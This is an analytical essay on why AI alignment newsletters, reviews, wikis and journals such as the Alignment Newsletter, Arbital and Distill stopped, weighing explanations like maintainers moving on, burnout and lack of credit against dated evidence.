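# Why reviews, newsletters and reference works on AI alignment stop, and what would keep them going

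## The projects, and which of them have stopped

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend, including systems far more capable than today's. Most of it is technical research. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the latest of three yearly surveys, covers work meant to prevent future AI systems from having large, harmful, unintended effects. This includes training models to follow instructions, giving them acceptable values, and containing models that may be working against their operators. The survey excludes policy, strategy and the deliberate misuse of AI. Researchers work at AI companies (firms that build the most capable models, such as Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI), universities, government institutes and non-profits, or on their own.

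Alignment researchers publish in several places. Many post papers on arXiv, a free server where authors can put up manuscripts without waiting for peer review. Companies publish a good deal on their own websites. OpenAI's system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, run to about 60 pages and contain much of its public safety work. Arguments and early results often appear on LessWrong, a public discussion site, or on the Alignment Forum, its smaller sister site for alignment researchers.

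Gathering this material takes a lot of work. To cover the twelve months to November 2025, Arb Research searched arXiv for three key phrases, collected papers by about 120 named researchers, processed every Alignment Forum post, followed Twitter for a year, and used link lists from four other people who monitor the field. The team found about 3,300 candidate links and included about 800 in the review. Keyword searches can miss relevant papers because some academics write "steerability" instead of "alignment", and a search for "alignment" also returns unrelated papers on sequence indexing.

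Because this literature is so scattered, looking in only one place can be misleading. In December 2020 Riedel and Deibel, in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, tried to count research on the safety of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world on a very large scale. Formal technical papers from 17 organisations with a safety focus fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. With blog posts included, the count of technical work rose from 125 to 161. Riedel and Deibel warned that a blog post is usually a smaller piece of research than a paper and that they had chosen the posts haphazardly, so we can't tell from either comparison whether the field shrank or grew that year.

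Readers therefore want somebody else to gather the research for them. This work is called synthesis, which means combining and explaining existing research instead of producing new results. It includes curation, which is selecting, sorting and recommending research for readers, and distillation, which is rewriting a hard idea so that others can learn it faster than from the original. Rohin Shah, who wrote the best-known newsletter in the field, did both. His *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021) distinguishes summaries that work as "advertisements", which give the problem and the result so that readers can decide whether to open the paper, from "explanations", which give the key insights so that readers don't need to open it. Over three years he shifted towards explanations.

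Demand for overviews of the field has persisted. Thomas and Eli (2022) spent about 75 hours describing two dozen research efforts in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* because, they wrote, no good source explained who was doing what and why. The post lists six earlier overviews.

### Five kinds of project

A digest summarises new work at short intervals. *Newsletters* (Multicore and Shah, 2020) defines the form as "collected summaries of recent events, posts, and academic papers". Shah was a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, when he started his Alignment Newsletter. He recalled in *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019) that he sent the first issue on April 9, 2018, to himself and one test recipient. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, later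 ran a digest of the top posts on LessWrong and on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their money and careers.

A writer who goes by Larks published a review each December that assessed the year's research to advise donors. The Shallow Review instead sorts papers under about 70 research agendas so that newcomers can see their options and find people to talk to. Its title is accurate, since the authors spent about two hours on each entry and are specialists in almost none of the material.

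A database holds a labelled record for each paper, so readers can search and count them. Riedel and Deibel built theirs in Zotero, a reference manager. They aimed for near-complete coverage of only one part of the field, the formal work that safety organisations had produced since 2016, which came to about 360 items. Their coverage of other work, about 570 more items, was patchier. They wanted to help donors judge those organisations and to prepare for a living review, a survey of research that its authors commit to updating.

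An explanatory journal publishes distillation as scholarly work in its own right, with editors and reviewers. The example is Distill, an online machine learning journal that explained ideas with interactive diagrams. It covered much more than alignment, but several of its editors and authors studied the inner workings of neural networks, which alignment researchers care about.

Arbital, AISafety.info and the Longterm Wiki are wikis, sets of linked pages that editors keep revising. Arbital published explanations of mathematics and alignment. AISafety.info answers common questions about the risks of AI. The Longterm Wiki, the newest of the three, covers AI risk and the organisations that work on it. A language model writes its pages under the direction of Ozzie Gooen, founder of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small non-profit that makes software for estimating and forecasting.

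These kinds overlap in practice. Shah kept a spreadsheet of every summary and advised busy readers to search it instead of reading the newsletter each week, which made his digest a database as well. The differences between them matter most after the work stops. An old issue of a digest is still a fair account of its week. When nobody extends a database, a reader who searches it and finds nothing cannot tell whether the research doesn't exist or just wasn't recorded. Wiki pages age worst, because they are written in the present tense and become false without any visible change.

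### Where nine projects stand

| Project | Kind | Start | Last output | People doing the work | Pay | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Newsletter | Digest | April 2018 | July 2022 | One main writer, up to nine others | Optional for contributors from 2019 | Lapsed |
| Larks's annual review | Annual review | 2016 | December 2021 | One | Unpaid | Lapsed |
| Distill | Explanatory journal | 2017 | September 2021 | Small editorial team | Unpaid | Lapsed; editors declared a hiatus in July 2021 |
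| Arbital | Wiki | About 2015 | About 2017 | Small staff and volunteer writers | Staff paid | Closed; pages on LessWrong since 2025 |
| TAI Safety Bibliographic Database | Database | December 2020 | May 2021 (a licence note) | Two | Not stated | Lapsed |
| Rethink Priorities' forum summaries | Digest | 2022 | 2023 | One | Paid | Stopped |
| AISafety.info | Wiki | 2023 (site launch) | No dated releases | Changing group of fellows and volunteers | Mixed | No announced end |
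| Longterm Wiki | Wiki | 2025–26 | No dated releases | One, directing a language model | Partly paid | Uncertain; host in maintenance mode since June 2026 |
| Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety | Annual review | 2023 | December 2025 | Five authors in 2024 | Paid (2025 edition) | Active; no 2026 edition yet |

Six of the nine projects have stopped. The Shallow Review is not late, since its 2025 edition came out in December and covered research up to November 30. Its makers have talked of replacing the yearly edition with one they update in real time.

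It is less clear whether the Longterm Wiki has stopped. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, Gooen (2026) announced on June 19 that the institute would keep its main software running but develop nothing new. He was leaving for a job at Google DeepMind, and QURI would have no full-time staff. He listed three tools that would keep running and two that QURI would wind down, but the wiki is on neither list.

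The number of people behind a project depends on when one counts. In September 2019, CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) listed eight active summarisers, all with the option of pay. By the 2021 retrospective, Shah had nine contributors in theory, but more than half had stopped writing and he was producing most of the text himself. For the Shallow Review, the number also depends on whether reviewers are included. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (technicalities, Stag and colleagues, 2024) had five authors, three of them using forum names, but for the following edition the team also asked ten friends to read the draft and fifty researchers to check the parts they knew.

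### What counts as a lapse

A project has lapsed if it was meant to continue but people have stopped updating it, whether or not anyone announced this. Three other situations can look like a lapse from outside.

A project can end as planned. Thomas and Eli wrote a single overview in 2022 and promised no second edition, so its age is not a sign of failure. A project can also be handed over to a new maintainer (the person whose continued work keeps it up to date). Handovers can be partial. Georg Arndt took over as publisher of the Alignment Newsletter in 2019 while Shah went on writing it. When LessWrong took in Arbital's pages in 2025, the text gained a new host (an organisation or website that houses a project and can appoint its next maintainer), but Arbital's own site and staff did not come back.

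The last is a long pause, which can be hard to tell from a lapse. Shah sent issue 171 on January 23, 2022 and then nothing for more than five months, so in June an outsider could not have known which it was. Issue 172, on July 5, opened with an apology and said he intended to go back to writing, though perhaps not weekly. Issue 173 followed on July 21, according to the dates in Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, the audio version. A copy of the issue list from July 2026 still ends at 173, so the newsletter has lapsed. Distill's editors called their own stop a "hiatus", but after five years it is a lapse too.

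The bibliographic database is a borderline case. Riedel and Deibel called it an initial version and expected its coverage of 2020 to improve, which suggests they meant the project to continue. But they made further work depend on readers' interest, and said a graduate student might like to maintain it for a year. It seems fairest to call it a lapse, though nobody had promised much.

Projects can also stop long before anyone announces it. In June 2026 Gooen said that QURI would wind down its forecasting tools Foretold and Metaforecast, and that they had not worked for some time. The date of a farewell post is the latest a project can have stopped, and the project often stopped earlier.

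### Who pays

Much of the money comes from a few funders who know the field well. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, which gives away mainly the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It paid for the 2025 Shallow Review. The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations from many people and makes smaller grants, often to individuals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes mostly the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Gooen thanked all three among QURI's backers, which suggests how small the circle is. A project that these funders turn down has few other places to apply. Volunteers also do much of the work. AISafety.info said its plans for the site, including more writing events and more "distillation fellowships" for people learning to write its answers, depended on both funding and volunteers' time.

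### Five explanations, and the evidence for them

Makers and onlookers have offered five explanations for why these projects stop.

1. One person did the work, then moved on to something else, and nobody took over.
2. The work is hard and tiring and earns little credit, so the people who do it wear out or go back to research of their own.
3. Funders will pay to start a project, but nobody pays for its upkeep.
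4. The field grew until the people covering it could no longer keep up.
5. Readers no longer needed the project, or its makers could not tell whether anyone did.

These explanations are hard to test because they are compatible. In the July 2022 issue, Shah wrote that he had been silent because he had been very busy and was "also a bit tired of writing it". The first reason fits the explanation that people move on, and the second fits the explanation that the work is tiring. The issue doesn't show which reason mattered more.

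Nearly all the testimony has this weakness, since it comes from the makers, who have some reason to choose the explanation that is kindest to colleagues, funders and readers. They also tend to describe whatever finally made them stop. Gooen's decisive reason was a job offer, but he also mentioned a tight computing budget and a growing worry that powerful AI may arrive soon. He might or might not have turned the job down if the budget had been larger.

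There are also only nine projects, and some of them draw on others. Riedel and Deibel used Larks's reviews and Shah's newsletter as sources and thanked Larks for comments, and the Shallow Review starts partly from other people's link lists. When one project stops, later ones lose a source, so the nine projects give less than nine independent pieces of evidence.

Projects that stopped without any announcement leave the worst gap in the record. Under the post that announced the bibliographic database, a reader asked whether there was any hope of an update or whether it was "on the backburner now". No reply appears under the question. The post survives because its authors wrote it carefully and other people linked to it. A newsletter that ran for three issues, or a spreadsheet shared with a dozen friends, would leave much less behind, and there is no way to know how many of those there were.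 Only projects that got far enough for somebody to miss them can be studied, which probably makes dramatic reasons for stopping look more common than they are and loss of interest look less common than it is.

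## First explanation: one person does the work and then moves on

Four of the nine projects depended on one writer for all or most of their text, and the bibliographic database depended on two. The first explanation for why such projects stop is that the writer eventually finds something better to do. People often take on this work early in their careers, when it helps them learn the field and become known in it. After a few years they have learned most of what the work can teach them, and their other options have improved, partly because of the project. At some point they stop, even if they are not exhausted, underpaid or ignored.

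One-person projects exist outside the nine too. Zach Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website that grades AI companies on their safety practices. He described it in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me". In December 2025 Shah told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that Stein-Perlman was still running it alone, perhaps half-time.

A more specific version of this explanation is that the work stops because AI companies hire the people who know the literature best. If so, the work should stop soon after they are hired, and we can check this by comparing the dates.

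### What the Alignment Newsletter cost its writer

The Alignment Newsletter is the best test of this explanation because Shah recorded his time and published the records. The newsletter began when someone at a CHAI seminar suggested that members take turns finding and sharing new papers. Shah already had a system for this, so he volunteered to do it alone. He added short summaries, which he was already writing for his own notes, and told colleagues which papers to read in full. He opened the newsletter to the public in April 2018, a little under two months after it began.

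In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Rohin Shah estimated that each issue took 15 to 20 hours. Two volunteers, Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks, supplied two to five of those hours, and he did the rest. Over the first year he had spent 700 to 800 hours on the newsletter. He would have spent about half of that time reading and summarising papers anyway, so the newsletter added 300 to 400 hours to his work. That was comparable to the time he had spent on two of his research projects combined, including the resulting papers, blog posts and talks.

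At the start, Shah wanted to read a lot of papers for his own benefit, and the newsletter added only four or five hours a week to what he would have done without it. By April 2019 it was adding eight to ten hours, a day or more of each working week. The total time he spent had hardly changed, because the volunteers' help roughly offset the longer summaries, but he was getting less out of the reading himself. At the start he would have done about two-thirds of the work anyway for his own learning, and a year later he would have done less than half.

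When he launched the newsletter, he privately committed to writing it for at least six months, provided that other people still found it valuable. By April 2019 this had become a rolling three-month commitment, under which he could decide to stop at any time but would then write for another three months and work out what should happen to the newsletter afterwards. He thought that a project's quality shouldn't rise and fall with the motivation of the person running it. He also thought that if several alignment newsletters had already started and then stopped, readers would expect the next one to fail and wouldn't subscribe. But he refused to treat each weekly issue as an obligation, so the newsletter could be late when he ran short of time.

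The Alignment Newsletter soon fell behind schedule. By August 2019 it was coming out every other week, and Shah had a backlog of more than 100 articles that he probably wanted to send out. In *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter*, Shah (2019) explained that there were "many other things that seem more important to do". He had become more optimistic about his other work and found reading papers less useful than he had at the beginning. More papers were also coming out. He was still a doctoral student, and his move to DeepMind was not announced for almost another year, so the drift away from the newsletter that this explanation predicts had begun without a company drawing him away.

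His remedy was to recruit people likely to write at least 20 summaries each, four of them in the first month, and a publisher who would spend one to three hours a week turning the text into an issue. He had not decided whether to pay them. He thought he could get a grant, but saw some risk that paperwork and taxes would take up the time the helpers saved him. He thought the arrangement had about an 80% chance of lasting. Just over five weeks later, CHAI announced the paid team of eight, with a formal process for new applicants.

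After the recruitment, the newsletter went back to weekly issues and Shah spent less time on it. He also found training people easier than he had expected. But most of the new contributors wrote a fair number of summaries and then gradually stopped contributing. Shah would have had to recruit every so often to keep the team going, and by April 2021 he had decided not to.

The reason he gave was that the newsletter had changed. In 2019 he wanted more writers, partly because he had noticed he was getting worse at reading an article from its author's point of view, and he hoped a team would show a wider range of opinion. Two years later his own view of alignment had settled. He was choosing fewer articles, largely by how well they fitted that view, and explaining them at greater length. He now described it as a newsletter about his views, which needed only one main writer.

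Shah's opinions made him harder to replace, because another summariser could take over a list of papers without readers noticing much but could not supply his opinions. In 2019 he had called them "probably the key feature", arguing that authors oversell their own work and readers need a researcher who wasn't involved to put the result in context. The mechanical work was already easy to hand over. A script built each email from his spreadsheet, and publishing an issue took him about half an hour before he passed that job to someone else.

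### Did the job at DeepMind end it?

CHAI (2020) announced on July 15, 2020 that Shah had accepted a research scientist post at DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, to begin when he finished his doctorate. In issue 122, Shah told readers that he had just started and expected to publish as normal. Issue 120 had appeared on October 7, according to a listing on GreaterWrong (2020), an alternative LessWrong reader, so if the newsletter stayed weekly, issue 122 came out around October 21. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Dissertation* (2021) confirms that he was working at DeepMind by January 1, 2021.

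Fifty-one more issues followed over the next 21 months. The table shows their pace by counting the issues sent after the first date in each row, up to and including the second. The 2022 dates are for the audio version, which may have come out a few days after the email.

| Period | Shah's employer | Issues | Weeks | Issues per ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 9, 2018 to October 7, 2020 | CHAI | 119 | 130 | 9.1 |
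| October 7, 2020 to April 9, 2021 | DeepMind, from about the third week | 25 | 26 | 9.5 |
| April 9, 2021 to January 23, 2022 | DeepMind | 26 | 41 | 6.3 |
| January 23 to July 21, 2022 | DeepMind | 2 | 26 | 0.8 |

Shah kept publishing the newsletter for a year and a half after DeepMind hired him. During his first half-year there, it came out slightly more regularly than it had while he was a student. It slowed over the next nine months and nearly stopped in 2022.

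Growing duties may still explain the slowdown, since it started six months into Shah's job and new employees often have light duties at first. By December 2025 he was the company's head of safety and alignment for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do most things a person can. But the slowdown would look the same if he had been losing interest, or if the longer explanatory issues took more work.

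The newsletter was fortnightly for a time while Shah was at CHAI, so it could slow down without a change of employer. In April 2021 he was puzzled to find that it had reached only issue 145, when a weekly newsletter should have been near 157. He then discovered that it had been fortnightly in the summer of 2019, and wrote that he had no memory of this, though it was his own project, less than two years had passed, and he had no reason to misrepresent it. Makers' explanations of why they slowed down therefore call for caution, and dates are better evidence where they exist.

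### Time, motivation and conflict of interest

Shah gave two reasons for his silence in 2022, lack of time and tiredness. He put the second in brackets, after the word "Realistically". His behaviour gives a little evidence about which mattered more.

When he ran out of time in 2019, he advertised for help, had eight active summarisers within weeks, and returned to a weekly schedule. He could have tried this again in 2022, but issue 172 advertised nine openings at other organisations, along with a prize and a bounty, and none at the newsletter. Someone who wanted the newsletter to go on and was short only of time would probably have advertised for help again. This inference is weakened by the standing invitation he had left in 2021 to anyone who would commit to about 20 summaries, and because extra summarisers would have saved him fewer hours once the newsletter consisted mainly of his own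 views. Still, the evidence leans towards a loss of motivation rather than a lack of time.

The first explanation could still be right, because part of Shah's motivation had come from what he was learning. He began by summarising papers that he wanted to read anyway. Once he had a firm framework of his own, he got less out of the same reading, and someone in that position may well say they are tired of it. A brief apology at the top of an issue isn't enough to tell us whether the work had also worn him out.

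He still valued curation in general. In the same 80,000 Hours interview, he praised Stein-Perlman for reading companies' long safety documents line by line, and said that if he had to change careers, work of that sort would be one of his top two choices. His example shows that someone can rate this kind of work very highly and still not do it, because they rank something else higher.

A third possible reason is conflict of interest, which a reader raised 18 months before Shah changed jobs. In the comments on *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, the reader suggested housing the newsletter in an existing organisation or, better, a small independent publisher, so that nobody would have to worry about getting "DeepMind (or whoever's) spin". The reader also guessed that editing it could soon be a full-time job.

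Shah was open about the conflict. In issue 122 he wrote that readers who had been taking his summaries of CHAI's work with a grain of salt should now do the same with DeepMind's. By issue 128, a standing note said that the newsletter gave his personal views and not his employer's. So he had a conflict of interest throughout, and the new job only changed which organisation it concerned.

Shah had kept strong criticism out of the public newsletter from the beginning, so the job did not silence an outspoken critic. He put that criticism in a private version for CHAI colleagues because he didn't want to alienate people and thought there was roughly a 90% chance that talking to a paper's authors would improve his opinion of it. The conflict of interest probably wasn't what stopped him, since the last issue led with DeepMind's own language models. It may have bothered him without his saying so,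 as people seldom volunteer such reasons, but he kept writing for 21 months despite it.

The move probably did more harm by changing who was responsible for the newsletter. CHAI had incubated it, and CHAI's staff were among the intended readers. When Shah left, he kept running the newsletter, and two people at other organisations helped publish it. DeepMind would have been an awkward host for a publication that reviewed DeepMind's research. So after October 2020, no organisation had both the standing and a reason to appoint another editor.

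The newsletter also ended without the steps Shah had committed to in 2019, which were to announce a decision to stop, write for three more months and arrange what came next. Instead he promised to return, sent one more issue and stopped again. Perhaps he had dropped the commitment by then, or perhaps he never decided to stop and so had no decision to announce. The introduction to the *Alignment Newsletter* page on LessWrong still calls it a weekly publication, and in May 2026 Shah's Effective Altruism Forum profile still described his writing for it in the present tense. Because he never closed the newsletter, there was never a vacancy for someone else to fill.

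Anyone who took over the *Alignment Newsletter* would have inherited its readers. According to its page on the forum, it had over 2,600 subscribers in December 2021 and still had over 2,600 in May 2022, after four months without an issue.

### A paid writer with a host: the forum summaries

Shah wrote the newsletter in time taken from other work, and for most of its last two years he had no host. Rethink Priorities' summaries had a host and time set aside for the work. For about eight months, one staff member wrote them every week and a narrator, Coleman Snell, recorded them as a podcast. The organisation paid for the work and had just surveyed its readers.

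Then the writer became a research manager for AI governance and strategy, still at Rethink Priorities. The organisation announced a break of four to six months while it thought about what the summaries should look like and hired somebody new to run them. It asked readers to stay subscribed. The summaries did not resume, and the last ones date from 2023.

This is the clearest example of the explanation. A capable writer got a more senior job, and the work stopped when they moved. No AI company was involved, and nobody had a conflict of interest. The writer said the project had been enjoyable. Departing staff tend to say that, but the announcement also contains no hint of exhaustion.

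A departure explains why a project needs a new maintainer, but not why it fails to get one. Most work continues when someone leaves because somebody else takes over, as when academic journals change editors every few years. Rethink Priorities could have appointed a replacement, intended to, and still had the mailing list and podcast channel, but did not. The survey may have been discouraging, the money may have gone to a position that seemed more useful, or the managers may have decided that readers were well enough served. The announcement recommended several substitutes, including a weekly digest from the forum and automatic narrations of popular posts. The organisation has given no public reason that would decide between these possibilities.

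The newsletter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-standing alignment non-profit in Berkeley, stopped in July 2022, the same month as Shah's, but came back 21 months later. *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024), the first new issue, opened with a recap of what the institute had been doing, including a change of strategy that made public communication and policy its top priority. The newsletter now directly served the institute's main goal. It was also largely about MIRI, whereas the forum summaries covered other people's posts on other people's websites. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a host is more likely to replace a maintainer when the project promotes the host's own work, which most synthesis does not do.

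### QURI's founder and what he could hand over

QURI is the clearest case in which hiring by an AI company may have ended a project. Ozzie Gooen published *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* a week before he started work on AI safety at Google DeepMind, and the institute's new research and development stopped at once. Shah also went to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind, but 51 more issues of his newsletter came out afterwards.

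Part of the difference is how much time each project took. Shah had always written his newsletter alongside his research, so he could continue it for a while after starting a new research job. QURI was Gooen's job, so he couldn't keep it while holding another.

Gooen said he had deliberated a lot and concluded that the DeepMind post had a higher expected value. One of the other pressures he mentioned, the worry that powerful AI may arrive soon, could affect any maintainer. Anyone who expects the decisive years to be close has a reason to drop work whose benefits come slowly, such as a reference work, which is mostly useful when people look things up later. If such expectations spread, maintainers will leave faster. A maintainer could instead conclude that a field moving this quickly needs somebody to keep track of it, but Gooen doesn't mention that argument in his account.

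Nuño Sempere worked on research at QURI for a few years and Slava Matyuhin then worked on its software, but for the last year it was mainly Gooen. The helpers had left first at the Alignment Newsletter too. Both projects came to rely on one person only at a late stage, so the explanation is incomplete unless it covers how they got there. Shah chose not to replace his contributors. Gooen had a small budget, and he said raising money for his kind of work was "definitely not trivial".

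Gooen did plan the upkeep carefully. Guesstimate and Squiggle Hub, which calculate with uncertain numbers, will stay online, as will RoastMyPost, which criticises draft posts. QURI will pay for hosting, install security updates and review outside contributions when it can. It has enough committed money to cover servers, software upkeep, legal costs and bookkeeping for at least four years. Gooen remains president of the board, and a couple of part-time contractors are staying on. He also published a collection of old drafts and notes, some going back to 2017, which he organised using Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

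No alignment newsletter or review among the nine ended with as much provision for its upkeep, but the provision suits software better than surveys of research. A calculator that worked in June 2026 will keep giving right answers as long as someone pays for the server and patches the security holes. A survey goes out of date even if the server keeps running, because someone has to read new papers and write about them, which is the job the maintainer has left. If QURI's money covers the Longterm Wiki at all, four years of hosting would keep it readable but not up to date.

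Gooen also got an offer to take over, which many departing founders never get. A commenter called Dawn wanted to continue QURI's mission, with more ranking and clustering of ideas and less quantification, and estimated the cost at about $1 million over two years. Gooen offered to talk and to mentor, but he was hesitant about a takeover, even by someone who wanted to run the existing tools. "QURI doesn't really have much to take over," he wrote, especially on the research side. It had a simple brand, a small community that knew its history, no staff and little intellectual property. He doubted that working inside QURI would be better than founding something new.

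He may be right about his own institute. Shah's newsletter had much more to pass on, including a mailing list of more than 2,600 people, a searchable record of every summary, a script that assembled the issues, and several former contributors who knew how to write for it. A new editor with different opinions would have produced a different newsletter, but would have started with four years of summaries and readers who expected to hear about alignment research.

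## Second explanation: the work is hard, tiring and earns little credit

The second explanation is that hardly anybody wants a job like editing the Alignment Newsletter. Very few people will write a clear account of a difficult subject, though many enjoy reading one. Those few get tired, because the work takes about as much skill and effort as original research and brings less recognition. The same conditions then discourage possible successors.

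This explanation combines a shortage of writers, exhaustion and a lack of credit, but a project can have one of these problems without the others. Arbital could not find enough writers. Distill found good authors, but its volunteer editors burned out helping them. These two projects are the best cases for the explanation because the people who stopped them published long accounts of what had gone wrong.

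### Arbital: eager readers and few writers

In the summer of 2014 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and one of the first people to work on alignment, asked a programmer called Alexei Andreev to build software for organising knowledge. Andreev looked up earlier attempts, found a "huge graveyard of projects", and said no. He changed his mind in January 2015, after failing to think of a better startup. Andreev told this story in *Arbital postmortem* (2018), while he was closing the company. Yudkowsky and two former colleagues reviewed it before he posted it, but Andreev warned that his memory was not particularly good and that some events might be out of order.

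Yudkowsky designed Arbital and Andreev wrote the code. The plan had five parts, to be built roughly in order: explanations, debate, notifications, ratings of what people wrote, and "karma" scores for the people. The explanations were meant to make Arbital a better Wikipedia. Each page would teach one concept, and the software would order the pages to suit what each reader already knew. Yudkowsky's description of the whole plan was 55 pages long.

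Arbital's main subject was to be AI safety, but Andreev and Yudkowsky thought the public would not accept the site as a general reference if most of it was Yudkowsky writing about AI, so they shifted to mathematics. Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined in about April 2016, and the team looked for people to write intuitive explanations of mathematical ideas by inviting individuals, holding a writing party and running a chat channel. At its height, Arbital had about a dozen regulars who wrote a few pages a week. It had between 50 and 200 readers a day, most of whom followed a link from Yudkowsky's older guide to Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in.

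The site's best pages included a new guide to Bayes' rule by Yudkowsky and a guide to logarithms by Nate Soares of MIRI. The team spent months adjusting the Bayes guide, and readers loved it. One commenter said it had taught him and his daughter something he had given up on understanding. The team hoped that a steady supply of such guides would draw readers, but the guides took a long time to write, and Andreev concluded that few people could write so well and had the time to do it unpaid.

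In August 2016 Arbital raised $300,000 from about nine investors, most of whom invested because of Yudkowsky. Around the same time, the team saw that the project was going badly. They had relied on Yudkowsky to decide which features to build and how, but he wasn't in the office, so they often had to wait for him. They took over these decisions and changed the product's focus from explanations to debate. Users would write blog posts and attach "claims" to them, and readers would vote on each claim by giving a probability that it was true. The new plan, posted on Arbital, was to give people room to work out early ideas as well as criticize finished theories. The team also argued, in *Arbital as single conversational locus*, that good discussion needs administrators and experts with real power, though either group can have too much.

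Andreev burned out at the beginning of 2017 and spent a month playing video games. When he came back he no longer believed in the debate pages. Rogstad and Zolayvar still did, and after long discussions they left. Andreev spent the rest of the year on Arbital 2.0, a blogging site aimed first at mathematicians, but from about the summer he often sat down to write code and couldn't. He compared this to January, when he had been "unable to even touch the laptop". At the end of the year he gave up and arranged for MIRI to take the software. The pages are now on LessWrong.

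Andreev learned that everyone he asked wanted to read intuitive mathematics, but almost nobody would spend the time to write it, even those who could. The debate pages had the same problem. In a 2017 announcement, *What's up with Arbital?*, he wrote that people were enthusiastic when he described a debate platform, and that it took him a while to realise they were imagining "someone else writing all the content". He didn't blame them, because he wasn't willing to write it either.

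His own exhaustion is fairly weak evidence for this explanation. He burned out writing software and arguing about strategy, and because he was the sole founder, the project stalled whenever he stopped working. Any project that depends on one person runs that risk, whatever its subject. The dozen regular writers don't seem to have burned out, and Andreev remembered them enjoying their small community.

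### Was the shortage of writers real?

Several readers of the account thought Andreev had put far too much into finding this out. One, who had startup experience, listed assumptions the team could have tested before building anything. They could have asked people to write explanations first. They could also have put one guide on a plain web page, which would have taken about a week, and counted how many readers signed up for more. Another reader pointed out that the team had seen that few people would write every time it looked at users' behaviour, and had kept building anyway.

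Andreev mostly accepted this. In 2015 he had wanted to release something small and watch how people used it, while Yudkowsky thought users could not give meaningful feedback until the tool was the best in the world for some particular task. Andreev had shown an early version to some people that April and got a lukewarm response. He thought this was because the vision was hard to explain, and that he should have shown people detailed mock-ups of the screens.

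Yudkowsky replied in the comments that his design had included incentives for writers, but the team ran out of time before building them. He said he had never predicted that the versions they built would attract many users. Another commenter found it odd that the team had left something so important until so late. The order of the plan partly explains the delay, since ratings and karma, which would have rewarded good writers, came fourth and fifth.

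None of this contradicts Andreev's finding. A simple test in 2015 would have saved a couple of years, but it would presumably have turned up the same shortage. The complaint that Arbital was hard to get into is more damaging, because it suggests that the team didn't give willing writers a fair chance. Readers of the 2017 announcement thought the site was open by invitation only, and one had tried to open an account and failed. By default, a visitor could only propose a comment, which the page's owner then had to approve. Andreev conceded that the team had probably made a mistake about openness. But he said they had approached people who were excited about the platform and already spent much of their time blogging, and that less keen people would have responded even less. That defence seems reasonable, because if enthusiasts wouldn't write, opening the site further would have helped only if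 it brought in a quite different sort of person.

One of the people invited in 2016 explained why they had never made more than a few small edits to Arbital, despite finding it almost too easy to write answers on Math.StackExchange, a question-and-answer site. There, the question gives the writer a topic and shows what the reader is confused about, and thanks and votes arrive quickly. An Arbital page had no particular reader, brought no personal credit and had to fit into a chain of other pages. The invited writer didn't want an explanation to depend on somebody else's pages, but also didn't want to write the whole chain alone, which meant keeping all the earlier steps in mind and guessing where an unknown reader would get lost.

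Andreev had noticed the same difference. He wrote that answering a question is quick and brings instant credit, whereas a wiki page takes a long time and brings little credit. When another commenter suggested that bloggers care mainly about prestige, he replied that he had come to the same conclusion in 2017.

Wikipedia is a counterexample, because its writers have produced millions of articles without bylines. A commenter who was among the first registered editors of the Czech Wikipedia said that a dedicated group of volunteers wrote most of it, with a hierarchy, feedback from colleagues and the prospect of gaining influence over a widely read site. Much of his early work was on rules and ways of settling disputes. He saw almost none of this at Arbital, although Andreev said that Eric Bruylant, who had worked with Wikipedia's community before, did some of it part time.

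Other commenters added that a Wikipedia article is easier to start and to correct, since it only has to be accurate, while an Arbital page had to teach. This seems right, and it limits what we can conclude from Arbital. People will write reference material without pay when they can do it in small pieces and someone notices, but a good explanation of a hard idea is difficult to divide up that way. AISafety.info is closer to the question-and-answer model and has not announced an end, but it pays some of its writers, so we can't credit the format alone.

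### Distill: editors who burned out

Distill attracted readers easily, and it did credit authors by name. Its founders set it up as a peer-reviewed journal in 2017 because they believed that universities and employers ignored explanations, interactive articles and visualisations for not being "real scientific publications". They thought more researchers would make such work if they could list it alongside their other papers.

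Distill did well early on. *Distill Update 2018*, published that August, reported more than a million readers and an average of 23 citations per paper. That average would have put Distill in the top 2% of journals in a standard index, but it had published only 12 papers, and the editors acknowledged that it is easier to publish only influential work when a journal publishes very little.

According to the same update, most researchers lacked the design skills for the kind of article Distill wanted, so the editors helped them with diagrams, structure and prose, which could take 20 to 80 hours per article. The editors were volunteers with research jobs and were "severely over-capacity". Some authors had waited a long time for a decision. A prize for outstanding explanations had drawn 59 entries, several of them whole lecture courses, and the editors had not managed to judge them.

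The editors tried to fix this. They rewrote the review policy, planned to replace hours of individual help with advice that many authors could use at once, and began recruiting. Arvind Satyanarayan, who worked on data visualisation, joined them. They also decided to take articles from beyond machine learning if they could find suitable editors, because few people were interested in both machine learning and this style of writing.

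Three years later, *Distill Hiatus* (July 2, 2021) announced a one-year break that the editors might extend indefinitely, and they have never ended it. They had already cut back on mentoring, but every article still needed a lot of work. Reviews had become slow and much like any other journal's, so authors had to meet the demands of an ambitious process without getting the help that was supposed to justify them.

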